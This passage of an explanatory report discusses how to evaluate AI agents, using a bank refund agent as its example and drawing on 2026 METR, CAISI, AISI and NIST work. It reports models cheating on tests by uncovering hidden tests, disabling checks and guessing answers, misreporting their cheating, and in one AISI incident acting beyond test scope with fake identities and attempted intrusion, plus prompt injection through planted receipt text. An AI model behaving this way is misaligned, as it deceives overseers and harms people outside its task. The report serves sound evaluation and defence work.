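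Evaluators have to decide what to do with the affected runs. Suppose the bank's agent attempts 100 disputes. It settles 60 properly, fails on 20, and gets a passing score on the last 20 by breaking the rules. If the bank counts those 20 as failures, the success rate is 60%. If it discards them, the rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%. If it counts them as successes, the rate is 80%.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, faced the same choice in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026), and the consequences were much larger. METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR detected more cheating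 by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In some runs, for example, the model uncovered a task's hidden tests or its expected answer.

| How METR treats the runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
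| As successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

The largest estimate is more than 20 times the smallest, and 11,400 hours is over five years of full-time work. A time horizon is much more sensitive than a success rate because it depends on the point where success falls to half, and there are few tasks near that point. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model wasn't significantly ahead of the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

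Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, so it may underestimate what the model can do. Discarding the runs where it cheated assumes that it would have done about as well on them as on the rest. If the model cheats more on hard tasks, that assumption is doubtful and the estimate would be too high. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model gets a passing score by any means, which is rarely what anyone wants to know.

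The bank should count a run in which the agent cheats as a failure, because an agent that pays a refund by getting around the bank's rules hasn't settled the dispute. It should also report the number of these runs separately, because an agent that breaks rules in 20 runs out of 100 is more dangerous than one that gives up in 20. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the bank should give both vendors' agents the same statement of what is forbidden.

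### What a record of actions adds to a score

Software that checks only the final result can't detect most cheating, because the evidence is in the transcript, the record of everything the agent did during a run. CAISI built a tool to search its old transcripts and had people confirm what the tool found. In one case, from a benchmark of real software bugs, a program stopped with an error because one of its internal checks failed under certain conditions. An agent running OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to fix the underlying problem but disabled the check instead. The tests passed and the agent got full marks, although the transcript showed that the bug was still there.

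The bank's agent might do something similar. If the test software counts how many disputes the agent closes, the agent could score well by marking difficult ones as withdrawn by the customer. The database would look tidy at the end, but the log would show that no customer had withdrawn anything.

Cheating changed few of the scores in CAISI's transcripts. On an internal version of a cybersecurity benchmark, at least 4.8% of runs succeeded by cheating, and on two other benchmarks around 0.3% did. But these averages can hide differences between models. On the benchmark of software bugs, 0.2% of runs passed by tailoring the code to the tests or removing checks. All of these runs came from o4-mini, which did this on five of its 498 tasks, or 1%, a rate that could matter when comparing two models whose scores are a percentage point apart.

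Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles in which an agent must find a secret string, all 14 models that CAISI examined tried at least once to guess the string without solving the puzzle. The guesses never worked, so they did not affect the scores.

Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reviewed 6,390 of them. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes problems such as models refusing the task and faults in tool use. If the bank's lookup tool returned an error in a tenth of the test runs, for instance, the agent would appear worse at settling disputes than it is.

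*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published in July 2026, suggests that asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat on the cybersecurity tasks at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading the models' written reasoning was not enough either, because it often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

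The bank should therefore rely on logs from its own tools, which record each lookup and payment regardless of what the agent writes about them. Somebody then has to read the logs. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using language models to sort through the transcripts and having people check what the models flag. The models did better when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. For the bank, the intended solution would be the clerk's original decision and the steps that led to it. CAISI also advises starting with models that flag too much, because people can dismiss false alarms but will never see the cases a model misses.

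### Measuring harm

The Princeton group's safety metrics are one way to quantify negative impacts. On τ-bench, the model that reviewed the transcripts looked for changes the customer hadn't requested, charges or refunds of the wrong amount, missing identity checks, exposure of other customers' personal data, and cases where a customer had persuaded the agent to break the rules. τ-bench's ordinary score would count a wrong refund as a failed task without giving the reason, and would not detect a skipped identity check.

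Each violation gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, according to its severity. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average weight of those violations. If a task has several violations, only the most severe counts. In the tracker, the share of tasks without a violation ranged from 67% to 99%. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and they were much less frequent in recent models than in older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which matters for a bank that wants its agent to issue refunds.

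The safety score can hide a rare disaster, as an average in a CoRIx tree can. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of cases scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, the same as an agent that does something disastrous in 1% of cases (1 − 0.01 × 1). The bank could accept the first agent but would have to reject the second, so it needs a separate limit for each level of severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a common pattern among agents, in which most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. It recommends that evaluators of systems that act on the outside world also assess whether the effects can be undone and whether people can stay in control.

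Rare harms are hard to find with so few tasks. Five attempts at each of 26 tasks make 130 runs, but the bank needs about 3,000 cases without a wrong payment to show that an agent meets its limit of one in 1,000. An agent with no serious violations in 130 runs could still have a true violation rate of about 2.3%, or higher because the runs repeat the same 26 tasks. Such a test can reveal an unsafe agent, but it is too small to show the bank that an agent is safe.

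The Princeton study also leaves out deliberate attacks. An attacker can send an agent messages directly or put instructions in material it reads, such as a web page or an attached document. The bank's agent reads receipts from merchants, and a fraudulent merchant could add a line of text telling the agent to refuse the customer's claim. An agent could follow that instruction even if it handles honest receipts perfectly.

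The bank could measure three kinds of harm on a copy of its systems:

- For unauthorised actions, it can compare the log with a list of what the agent may do in each type of case.
- For data exposure, it can add invented customers with distinctive details and search everything the agent sends out for those details.
- For hostile content, it can include documents with planted instructions and count how often the agent acts on them.

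As in the ARIA pilot's red teaming, outsiders may think of attacks that the bank's own staff would miss. CAISI describes red-teaming competitions, in which participants compete to develop new attacks on models and their defences, as a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are. A low success rate in such a competition can still leave the bank exposed to repeated attacks. If one attempt in 200 succeeds and attempts are independent, a fraudster has a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) and is almost certain to succeed within 1,000. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so the bank should combine a low success rate with a limit on how often one person can try.

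### Tests that reached real people

Agents can also do harm during the test itself. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI's security team discovered this after noticing unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026. In ten of the test's 122 runs, which covered seven models, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

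AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It found no evidence of real-world harm, though a few actions had limited effects, and it says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided. The incident shouldn't be taken as typical of agents in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. The agents didn't break out of the test environment, since they already had open access to the internet.

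Several mistakes in the test made the behaviour more likely. In some runs, wrong instructions gave the agent reason to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where the task could be solved as intended. Nobody had told them not to deceive people or use the internet in this way, because AISI hadn't thought it necessary. The behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody noticed for three days because the monitoring wasn't built to watch the test as it ran. In a separate AISI test that had accidentally been made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. It failed because those systems were well secured.

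AISI mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had also recently reported incidents. It concludes that harm can come from agents that exceed their authority in a research setting, as well as from people who misuse public agents.

### What a test environment has to guarantee

A bank's refund agent is very different from an agent in a cybersecurity test with the safeguards off, but the bank would also be giving its agent tools and a goal and leaving it to work alone. The bank should be able to guarantee several things before it starts its own assessment.

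- **Nothing real is within reach.** Besides its invented customers, the bank's test copy needs an email system that delivers nowhere. AISI now requires a reason for any internet access, and CAISI runs its coding tests fully offline. The bank may have to leave one connection open, to the AI developer's servers where the model runs, and should block everything else.
- **Someone can stop the test.** Monitoring should flag a forbidden action while the agent is running, and a named person should have the authority to end the run.
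- **The task has a permitted solution, and the rules are clear.** The bank may well want to include disputes that the agent can't settle. In those cases, passing the dispute to staff should count as a success, so that the agent always has an acceptable way to finish.
- **The answers and the scoring software are out of the agent's reach.** The clerks' original decisions shouldn't be in the database that the agent searches.
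- **Every run starts clean.** Resetting the bank's copy between runs won't remove anything that an agent leaves elsewhere. In the AISI incident, one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.
- **The record is complete, and the agent can't change it.** The tools should write the log to a place that the agent has no access to.

AISI's general principle is that containment should hold even if the model tests its boundaries, which is another reason to build the $200 limit into the refund tool.

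An agent that behaves well in the closed environment may meet things in real use that the bank did not think to copy. The bank can partly reduce this risk by adding the real connections one at a time after the closed test, beginning with those that only read data. When it finally connects the payment system, a member of staff should approve every refund until the bank has enough evidence from the logs to relax that rule.

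## Measuring inside an agent and after deployment: NIST's work of spring 2026

Once the bank's agent handles real disputes, its logs provide evidence that no earlier test could. In spring 2026 NIST worked on two ways to collect such evidence, building checks into an agent that run while it works and monitoring the whole system in use. CAISI did part of this work, and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), which researches how to measure AI, did the rest.

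### The request for information and the AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI began with a public call for evidence on security, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which ran from 8 January to 9 March. It covers only agents whose actions make lasting changes outside the agent, so it applies to the bank's agent but not to a chatbot that only answers questions. CAISI asked about attacks through material that a model reads or learns from, and about backdoors planted in a model. It also asked about models that nobody has tampered with but that still do harm, for instance by meeting a goal in a way that the person who set it didn't want.

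In one of the five parts, on assessment, CAISI asks how developers can find weaknesses before release, how to detect incidents afterwards, and how to assess a particular agent when not every threat applies to it. It also asks what AI developers should tell the companies that build on their models. Another part includes questions about monitoring the places where agents act and about how far organisations can undo an agent's unwanted actions.

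On 17 February CAISI launched a broader programme, described in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. CAISI runs it with ITL, the National Science Foundation and other agencies. They want people to adopt agents with confidence, and agents to act securely for their users and work smoothly with other software. The programme supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols (shared rules for how agents communicate with tools and each other), and research on agents' security and identity.

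Evaluation is a small part of this programme. The programme's page, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), lists it under research, where NIST says it develops security evaluations to inform protocols and help consumers compare products. The work on identity could help the bank establish which agent made a payment and on whose authority. Neither the security evaluations nor the identity work would measure whether the agent settles disputes correctly.

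In May, CAISI summarised the replies to its request in NIST AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. They also thought that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

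Some of the individual requests bear more directly on evaluation. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists a call from Google for benchmarks designed for agents. It also lists objections from Anthropic and Microsoft, which argue that the federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an agent that causes harm while using access it is supposed to have. The bank could run into this problem if its agent refunds a stranger. Nobody has broken in, so a team that counts only break-ins would record no incident.

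AI 800-5 is a summary, not guidance. As of early December 2026, NIST doesn't seem to have published guidelines on evaluating agent security, although it promised guidelines under the Initiative "in the months ahead". Its most detailed advice on testing agents is still the January draft on benchmarks.

### Where a measurement probe sits

At a webinar on 7 April, ITL presented measurement probes, automated tools that check an agent's work while the agent is doing it.

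The scaffolding in the bank's agent connects the language model to the lookup and refund tools, which access the bank's records and payment system. A probe is an extra step in the scaffolding, so it can examine an intermediate result before the agent continues. The bank could place one between the agent's written decision and the refund.

NIST's slides from the webinar, *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems*, describe probes as "adversarial verifiers", meaning that a second system looks for faults in the first one's output. The probe isolates a claim the agent has made, and a language model follows a fixed rubric to compare it with the source the agent cited. The model then returns a structured verdict with a rationale explaining how the source supports the claim or fails to.

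The verdicts go into an audit trail that other software can read. The scores run from 0 to 1, according to *A New NIST ITL Project Can Help Build Trust in Federal AI*, an account of the webinar by Buccigrossi, a government contractor's chief technology officer. In its announcement of the webinar, NIST explains that tracing an agent's decision requires reconstructing its reasoning, tool use and other evidence. An examiner who asked the bank why the agent had refused a customer could then see which rule the agent relied on, where it found that rule, and the probe's verdict on whether the rule supported the refusal.

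### The deep-research example

ITL built its demonstration around deep research, in which an agent reads many documents and writes a report with citations. This task suits a demonstration because the documents determine which answers are correct, and anyone can follow a citation back to its source. The same program can handle legal texts, scientific papers or security standards.

The code is public. NIST describes the process in *Demo Codebase for agentic-research-measurement-probes*, the catalogue entry for the first release in March 2026, and on the project page, *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*.

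1. A user supplies a research question and a set of documents that people have chosen as authoritative.
2. The program goes through every chunk of every document and judges whether it is relevant to the question.
3. A model writes a report from the relevant material, with a footnote for each source it relies on.
4. After each section of the report, three probes score every citation.
5. The program stores the results beside the report as an audit trail.

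In the example on the slides, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses an introductory computer science textbook to write about in-memory computing, which means keeping all of a program's data in fast memory instead of on disk. In one sentence, it writes that the technique can cut query times from seconds or minutes to milliseconds, and it cites a passage in the book. The table shows what each probe would check, with invented failures in the last column.

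| Probe | Question | How the sentence could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the passage state or clearly imply the claim, and contradict none of it? | The passage says that memory is faster than disk but gives no times. |
| Completeness | Does the sentence keep the passage's meaning, certainty and main trade-offs? | The passage also warns that memory loses its contents when the power fails. |
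| Sufficiency | Is the passage strong enough evidence for a claim this broad? | The passage describes one company's database, but the sentence covers all of them. |

The three probes overlap, although NIST calls them mutually exclusive. If the report changes a source's "suggests" to "proves", it should fail the completeness probe for changing the certainty, and the sufficiency probe because the source can't support a claim of proof. Adding up the failures would count this mistake twice.

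A claim can also pass all three probes and be false, because the textbook may be wrong. Citation probes can't score sentences without footnotes or important topics that the report leaves out. NIST plans probes for whole sections that would check coverage. The demonstration also avoids a common source of error by using a fixed collection and reading all of it. An agent that has to search for its evidence may miss an important document.

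The bank could adapt the method fairly easily, since it has written rules and account records to check against. Suppose the agent writes that a customer should get $86 back because the record shows two identical charges and the bank's rules require refunds of duplicates. The faithfulness probe would check whether both charges are in the record. The completeness probe might reveal that the rule excludes duplicates the merchant has already reversed, and the agent could then check for a reversal before refunding the customer.

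However, unlike ITL's test agent, which produces a report, the bank's agent moves money, so it could write a completely accurate note and still send the refund to the wrong account. The bank needs ordinary software to compare the payment with the note, as well as a probe to check the note. The audit trail is also stronger evidence of what the agent looked up and did than of why. In AISI's tests, a model's written reasoning often did not mention that it had cheated.

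### Validating the verifier

The idea of an automatic verifier comes from reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a method developers use to train agents. A model attempts many tasks, and software rewards it when it succeeds, for instance when its code passes a set of tests. NIST proposes to use such verifiers to measure factual grounding while an agent works. The slides describe automated verifiers as objective, in contrast to human feedback. That is reasonable for code tests, which either pass or fail. But whether a passage supports a sentence is often a matter of judgement, and in ITL's probes a language model makes that judgement, so the verifier can also be wrong.

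Even a good verifier can give a misleading picture when faults are rare. Suppose the bank's agent makes 1,000 citations and 20 of them are unsupported. The probe catches 90% of the bad citations and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It will flag 18 bad citations and 49 good ones, so only 27% of its alarms are real. The audit trail would show a failure rate of 6.7%, when the true rate is 2%. The bank can correct for this if it knows how often the probe errs:

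true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2%. To find the two error rates, staff would have to judge a sample of citations without seeing the probe's verdicts. The sample must include citations that the probe passed, because staff who read only the flagged ones will learn about the false alarms but not about the faults that the probe missed.

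Other researchers have worked on the same problem. *LiveResearchBench* (2025), which evaluates 17 deep-research systems, uses automated scoring designed to agree closely with human judgements. Such agreement is necessary but can hide shared mistakes, because a person reading quickly may, like the model, fail to notice that a caveat is missing. NIST says the project could eventually provide "fully characterized measurements" of grounding, so for now the probes are a promising method with unsettled error rates.

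The bank should probably use different models for the agent and the probe, since two copies of the same model may well misread a rule in the same way. A merchant who plants instructions in a receipt could also target the probe, so checking against the bank's own records is safer.

Letting the agent see the verdicts and try again should often improve its work, but it weakens the final score as a measurement. Buccigrossi presents this feedback as a strength of the design, and NIST's slides list automatic correction among the next steps. Suppose an unsupported claim has a 10% chance of passing the probe each time, and the agent keeps rewording it without finding better evidence. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). The bank should therefore record the verdict on the first draft and every rewrite, and send a case to staff after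 one or two failures.

### What the June 2026 proof shows

Probes and tests both rely on rules written in advance. On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the agency, that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST argued that organisations should therefore monitor and update their AI systems continuously. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics. The final version appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

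The paper starts with an idealised AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power, and a policy that forbids some prompts. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding a harmless opening to one produces a longer forbidden prompt. A checker is a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. Vassilev shows that for any such checker there is a true statement, connected with the forbidden prompts, that it can never verify.

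The statement is that, for a forbidden prompt x and a large number n, every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.

1. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the claim must be true for infinitely many of them.
2. Now suppose the checker could verify the claim for some prompt. Someone could write a program that tries every forbidden prompt with every possible proof, stops when the checker accepts, and outputs that prompt.
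3. This search program is short. If n is a million, writing n down takes 20 bits. If the rest, including the checker and the policy, takes 50,000 bits, the program has 50,020 bits in total.
4. So a program far shorter than a million bits outputs a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. The claim is false, yet the checker accepted it, which is a contradiction.

The checker therefore cannot verify any of these claims, although infinitely many are true. Gregory Chaitin proved a general result of this kind in 1974, and Vassilev applies it to prompts.

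Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that output a prompt. A guardrail only has to decide whether the prompt is forbidden, and the proof doesn't show that it must ever get this wrong.

As a counterexample, suppose the bank's customers could only choose from a menu of ten requests and the system blocked all other text. Infinitely many prompts would be forbidden and the theorem would apply, but no forbidden prompt would get through. Such an agent would be much less useful, because the bank wants customers to explain their problems in their own words. The theorem doesn't establish a trade-off between flexibility and security, though there may be one.

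Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. In one of the proof's two cases, short programs can output all the forbidden prompts, so the claim about length is false. He counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't verify the claim, but a sound checker should not verify a false claim. Because the number of prompts is finite, a complete list of correct decisions also exists in principle, though nobody could write it down.

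The practical argument is much better than the formal one. A message of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10⁸⁰ possible forms, so nobody can test them all. Language is ambiguous, and attackers can disguise a request as fiction, spread it over several messages or hide it in a document. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks almost always succeeded against agents. This evidence supports continuous testing without the argument from Gödel.

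NIST reports three recommendations from Vassilev. Red teams should keep looking for new adversarial prompts, developers should update the guardrails against what they find, and organisations should prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack works. The aim is to make finding a new weakness cost more than attackers can afford. The proof doesn't show how close the bank is to that point, how often to update the guardrails or how much each update helps. An update may also make the agent refuse honest customers, so the bank should rerun its ordinary tests after each one.

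Vassilev says there will always be a prompt that could defeat any defensive infrastructure, but that doesn't mean all the bank's defences are equally weak. A refund tool that can only pay the card used for the disputed charge doesn't interpret language, so no prompt can make it pay another card unless its code contains a mistake.

### Monitoring deployed systems

CAISI had already examined how organisations monitor AI systems after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), published in March as NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, which involved about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues give three reasons why tests before release aren't enough. Most take place in controlled conditions, the same input can lead to different behaviour, and some models can apparently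 detect that they are being tested.

They divide monitoring into six categories, which the bank could use as a checklist.

| Category | What the bank might track |
|---|---|
| Functionality | How often staff agree with a random sample of the agent's decisions |
| Operation | Response times and failures of the lookup and refund tools |
| Human factors | Whether customers understand refusals, and whether staff still check the agent's notes |
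| Security | Planted instructions in receipts, and repeated attempts by one person |
| Compliance | Whether disputes meet legal deadlines |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether some groups of customers lose disputes more often than others |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. Their report records what people find difficult but doesn't test any method of monitoring, so it is more useful for planning than for choosing a tool.

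A recurring difficulty is the lack of ground truth, meaning reliable correct answers to compare with the system's output. In a test, the bank already knows how its clerks settled each dispute. In live cases it has only the agent's decision, and a customer whose claim the agent wrongly refused may never complain. User surveys won't solve this problem, and one participant warned that people tend to ignore them unless they are unhappy.

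The bank could have staff decide 50 randomly chosen disputes a day without seeing the agent's answer. Suppose the agent normally agrees with them 94% of the time, and a new kind of scam lowers this to 90%. One day's sample has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the bank could easily miss the drop. A week's sample of 350 has a standard error of about 1.3 points and would usually be enough to detect it, but by then the agent would have been making additional mistakes for a week.

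Sampling is much worse at finding rare harms. If the agent begins paying the wrong person in one case in 1,000, a weekly sample of 350 would contain no such case about 70% of the time. The bank should instead have software check the recipient of every refund against the card used for the disputed charge. For harms that software can't recognise, the bank has to rely on larger samples, complaints and staff who notice something odd.

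Rao and colleagues also describe conflicts between monitoring and other goals. Detailed logs help investigators but may contain private information about customers. People tend to measure whatever they already have data on, and Goodhart's law applies to monitoring too. Logs from different parts of a system may be hard to combine, which matters when the vendor holds some and the bank holds others. Participants also complained that it was unclear what to do when monitoring detects an anomaly. The bank should decide this before launch, for example by requiring staff approval for every refund whenever weekly agreement falls below 91%.

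### Comparing the three sources of evidence

Each method is good at something the others do badly.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Score before use | How two agents compare on the same cases, and whether one is good enough to try, before any customer is at risk | How the agent will handle new kinds of dispute, or customers who adapt to it |
| Probe during a run | Whether a particular claim matches its source, in time to stop the next action | Whether the source is true, the action is right or the probe itself is accurate |
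| Monitoring in use | How the agent performs with real customers, and whether this is changing | What would have happened with another agent, or whether harms that nobody detects are absent |

Suppose a fraudster starts sending forged receipts in June. The benchmark the bank built in March contains none, so the agent's score stays at 94%. A probe passes the agent's note because it describes the receipt accurately. The bank learns of the fraud only when staff review the sampled cases or merchants object. But if the agent misquotes a refund rule, a probe may catch the error before the customer sees it, while monitoring might take weeks to reveal a pattern.

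The bank's spending should depend on which mistakes it can undo. It can correct a wrong refusal a week later at modest cost, so checking a sample afterwards may be enough. A large payment to a stranger is hard to recover, which justifies checking every payment beforehand, even if that delays some honest customers.

The methods also improve one another. Rao and colleagues want findings from deployed systems to inform the tests run before release. After June, the bank could add forged receipts to its benchmark and include some in the sample it uses to check its probes. It should keep the March cases as a separate set, because if it replaced them, it couldn't tell whether a lower score came from a worse agent or a harder test.

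## The TEVV-Athlon draft of August 2026, applied to an agent

On 7 August 2026, NIST published a first draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, numbered AI 200-2, and asked for comments. It describes a method for planning a whole assessment, from an organisation's objectives to a conclusion about its AI system. Comments closed on 6 October.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls for a TEVV methodology. The new method is meant to produce evidence that a system can meet the goals of a person or organisation while minimising negative impacts. NIST thinks organisations need to customise their measurements because people use AI in so many ways. The method covers statistical models, large language models, models that handle images or sound as well as text, and agents. A hospital could use it for a program that predicts missed appointments, and the bank could use it for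 its agent.

Marks (2026) points out in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that NIST gives no standard list of tests that every system must pass. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts the method with one-size-fits-all tests. The organisation must set the objectives, choose the measures and decide what results are good enough. Two companies could therefore both follow the method and assess the same agent in very different ways.

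### Events, Tools and Blocks

The method produces a TEVV-Athlon, an assessment that examines an AI system with what NIST calls "a set of Events and Tools which produce data on Blocks". The Blocks relate to measurement concepts, the qualities the organisation wants to know about. A short UMBC notice, *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* (2026), describes Blocks as targeted measurement domains.

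A driving test has a similar structure, on the most natural reading of these terms. The measurement concept is safe driving, which is too broad to score directly, so the examiner looks at narrower areas, the Blocks, such as observation, control of the car and response to road signs. The Events are what the learner does, such as driving through town and parking. The Tools are what the examiner uses to collect the results, such as a score sheet or a dashboard camera.

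One Event can produce data on several Blocks, just as a drive through town shows both a learner driver's observation and their control of the car. A Block may also need several Events, because a learner who checks the mirrors in town may forget to on a motorway.

An organisation should probably report the results of each Block separately, because a total score can hide a serious harm, as an average can in the ARIA pilot's measurement trees.

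### The four stages

Marks names the four stages. An organisation begins with its objectives, then works out what to measure, how to measure it and what the evidence means. The table adds the inputs, decisions and outputs that this order implies.

| Stage | Inputs | Decisions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulate and organise | What the organisation wants from the system, and what it wants to avoid | What each objective means, and which matters most | Written objectives |
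| Define and construct | The written objectives | Which Blocks to measure, with which Events and Tools, on how many cases | A TEVV-Athlon that is ready to run |
| Apply and measure | The TEVV-Athlon and the system | How to run each Event and handle faults | Data on each Block |
| Synthesise and interrogate | The data | What the results mean together, and how far to trust them | Information that supports a decision |

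*CIRCLE* (2026), a research framework that came out six months before NIST's draft, also starts from objectives, in this case the priorities of the people affected by a system rather than existing datasets. Evaluators turn those priorities into measurable concepts and coordinate several methods so that they can trace each result back to a priority.

NIST constructs an example TEVV-Athlon in the draft and adds practical guidance on conducting one. The example here is a separate illustration. It concerns an online retailer that is considering an agent to handle refund requests, and the choice of Blocks, Events and Tools is not NIST's. The retailer gets 100,000 requests a year and has two objectives:

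- The agent should settle 80% of requests without staff.
- The agent should make at most 1 unauthorised refund per 1,000 requests.

Over a year, that means 80,000 requests settled and no more than 100 unauthorised refunds.

### Articulate and organise: what the retailer wants

Both objectives contain a number, but the retailer still needs to define when a request counts as settled. Otherwise, an agent that refused every request would settle 100% of them without staff. A request should count only if the agent reaches the outcome that the refund rules require and staff don't have to reopen the case after a complaint.

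The retailer also defines an "unauthorised" refund as one that breaks the rules and that no member of staff has approved. The agent could issue one in four ways: by paying someone other than the buyer, paying more than the buyer spent, refunding an item that came back late or not at all, or accepting without adequate evidence a claim that goods arrived damaged.

The retailer must also specify whether the rate of unauthorised refunds is measured per request or per refund. If 60% of requests end in a refund, 1 unauthorised refund per 1,000 requests is the same as 1 per 600 refunds. A vendor who reported the rate per refund and a retailer who expected it per request could disagree about whether the agent was good enough.

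Neither objective directly protects a customer who is owed money and doesn't get it. The agent could meet the 80% target and still wrongly refuse all the other customers. This is a weakness of starting from the organisation's own goals, so *CIRCLE*'s focus on affected people is a useful addition. The retailer therefore adds a third objective, that the agent should wrongly refuse at most 2% of requests.

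The retailer wants less work for its staff, so it's also worth checking whether the 80% target would deliver that. *CIRCLE* asks evaluators to follow a system's effects through real workflows to the outcomes for people and organisations. Suppose staff now spend an average of six minutes on a request, or 10,000 hours a year. The agent will mostly settle the easy requests and leave the hard ones. If the remaining 20,000 requests take 15 minutes each, staff will still spend 5,000 hours on them, so an agent that settles 80% of requests would save only half of the staff time.

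By the end of this stage, the retailer has written down three objectives in order of priority, with the limit on unauthorised refunds first. It has also recorded the decision the assessment will inform, which is whether to let the agent issue refunds without staff approval.

### Define and construct: choosing the parts

The retailer chooses five Blocks. The first two rows of the table concern performance and the other three concern negative impacts.

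| Block | Measurement concept | Events | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests settled | Effectiveness | Replay of past requests, field testing | Software that compares each outcome with the correct one |
| Repeatability | Agent reliability | Repeated and reworded requests | Software that compares the outcomes of five attempts |
| Unauthorised refunds | Safety of payments | Replay of past requests, red teaming | Software that checks each payment against the order, and staff who review damage claims |
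| Wrongful refusals | Fair treatment of customers | Replay of past requests, field testing | Staff who judge the request without seeing the agent's decision |
| Data exposure | Privacy | Red teaming | A search of outgoing messages for the details of invented customers |

For the replay, the retailer draws a random sample of last year's requests, has staff check the correct outcome for each one, and runs the agent on a copy of its systems. Field testing and red teaming are the methods NIST used with people in the ARIA pilot. According to Marks, NIST also recommends several complementary approaches in the new draft and stresses testing in real conditions. The retailer could also add a measurement probe as a Tool to check whether the agent's notes match the refund rules they cite.

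To choose attacks for the red team, the retailer might start from a draft taxonomy that NIST (2026) released in November. It classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and has a separate index for attacks on agents. A ready-made list won't cover tricks specific to refunds, so the red team should include some of the retailer's own fraud investigators.

### How many cases the retailer needs

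The calculation behind the bank's 3,000 cases works for any limit. Suppose the agent makes an unauthorised refund with probability p on each request, and the test cases are independent. The chance of seeing none in n cases is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If the test finds none, the retailer can rule out any p for which that chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

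| Test cases with no unauthorised refund | Rate that the result supports, at 95% confidence | Unauthorised refunds still possible in 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | below about 1% | up to about 1,000 |
| 1,000 | below about 0.3% | up to about 300 |
| 3,000 | below about 0.1% | up to about 100 |

Only the last row supports the retailer's limit. Testing 300 cases ten times each wouldn't be a substitute, because repeated attempts at the same request aren't independent.

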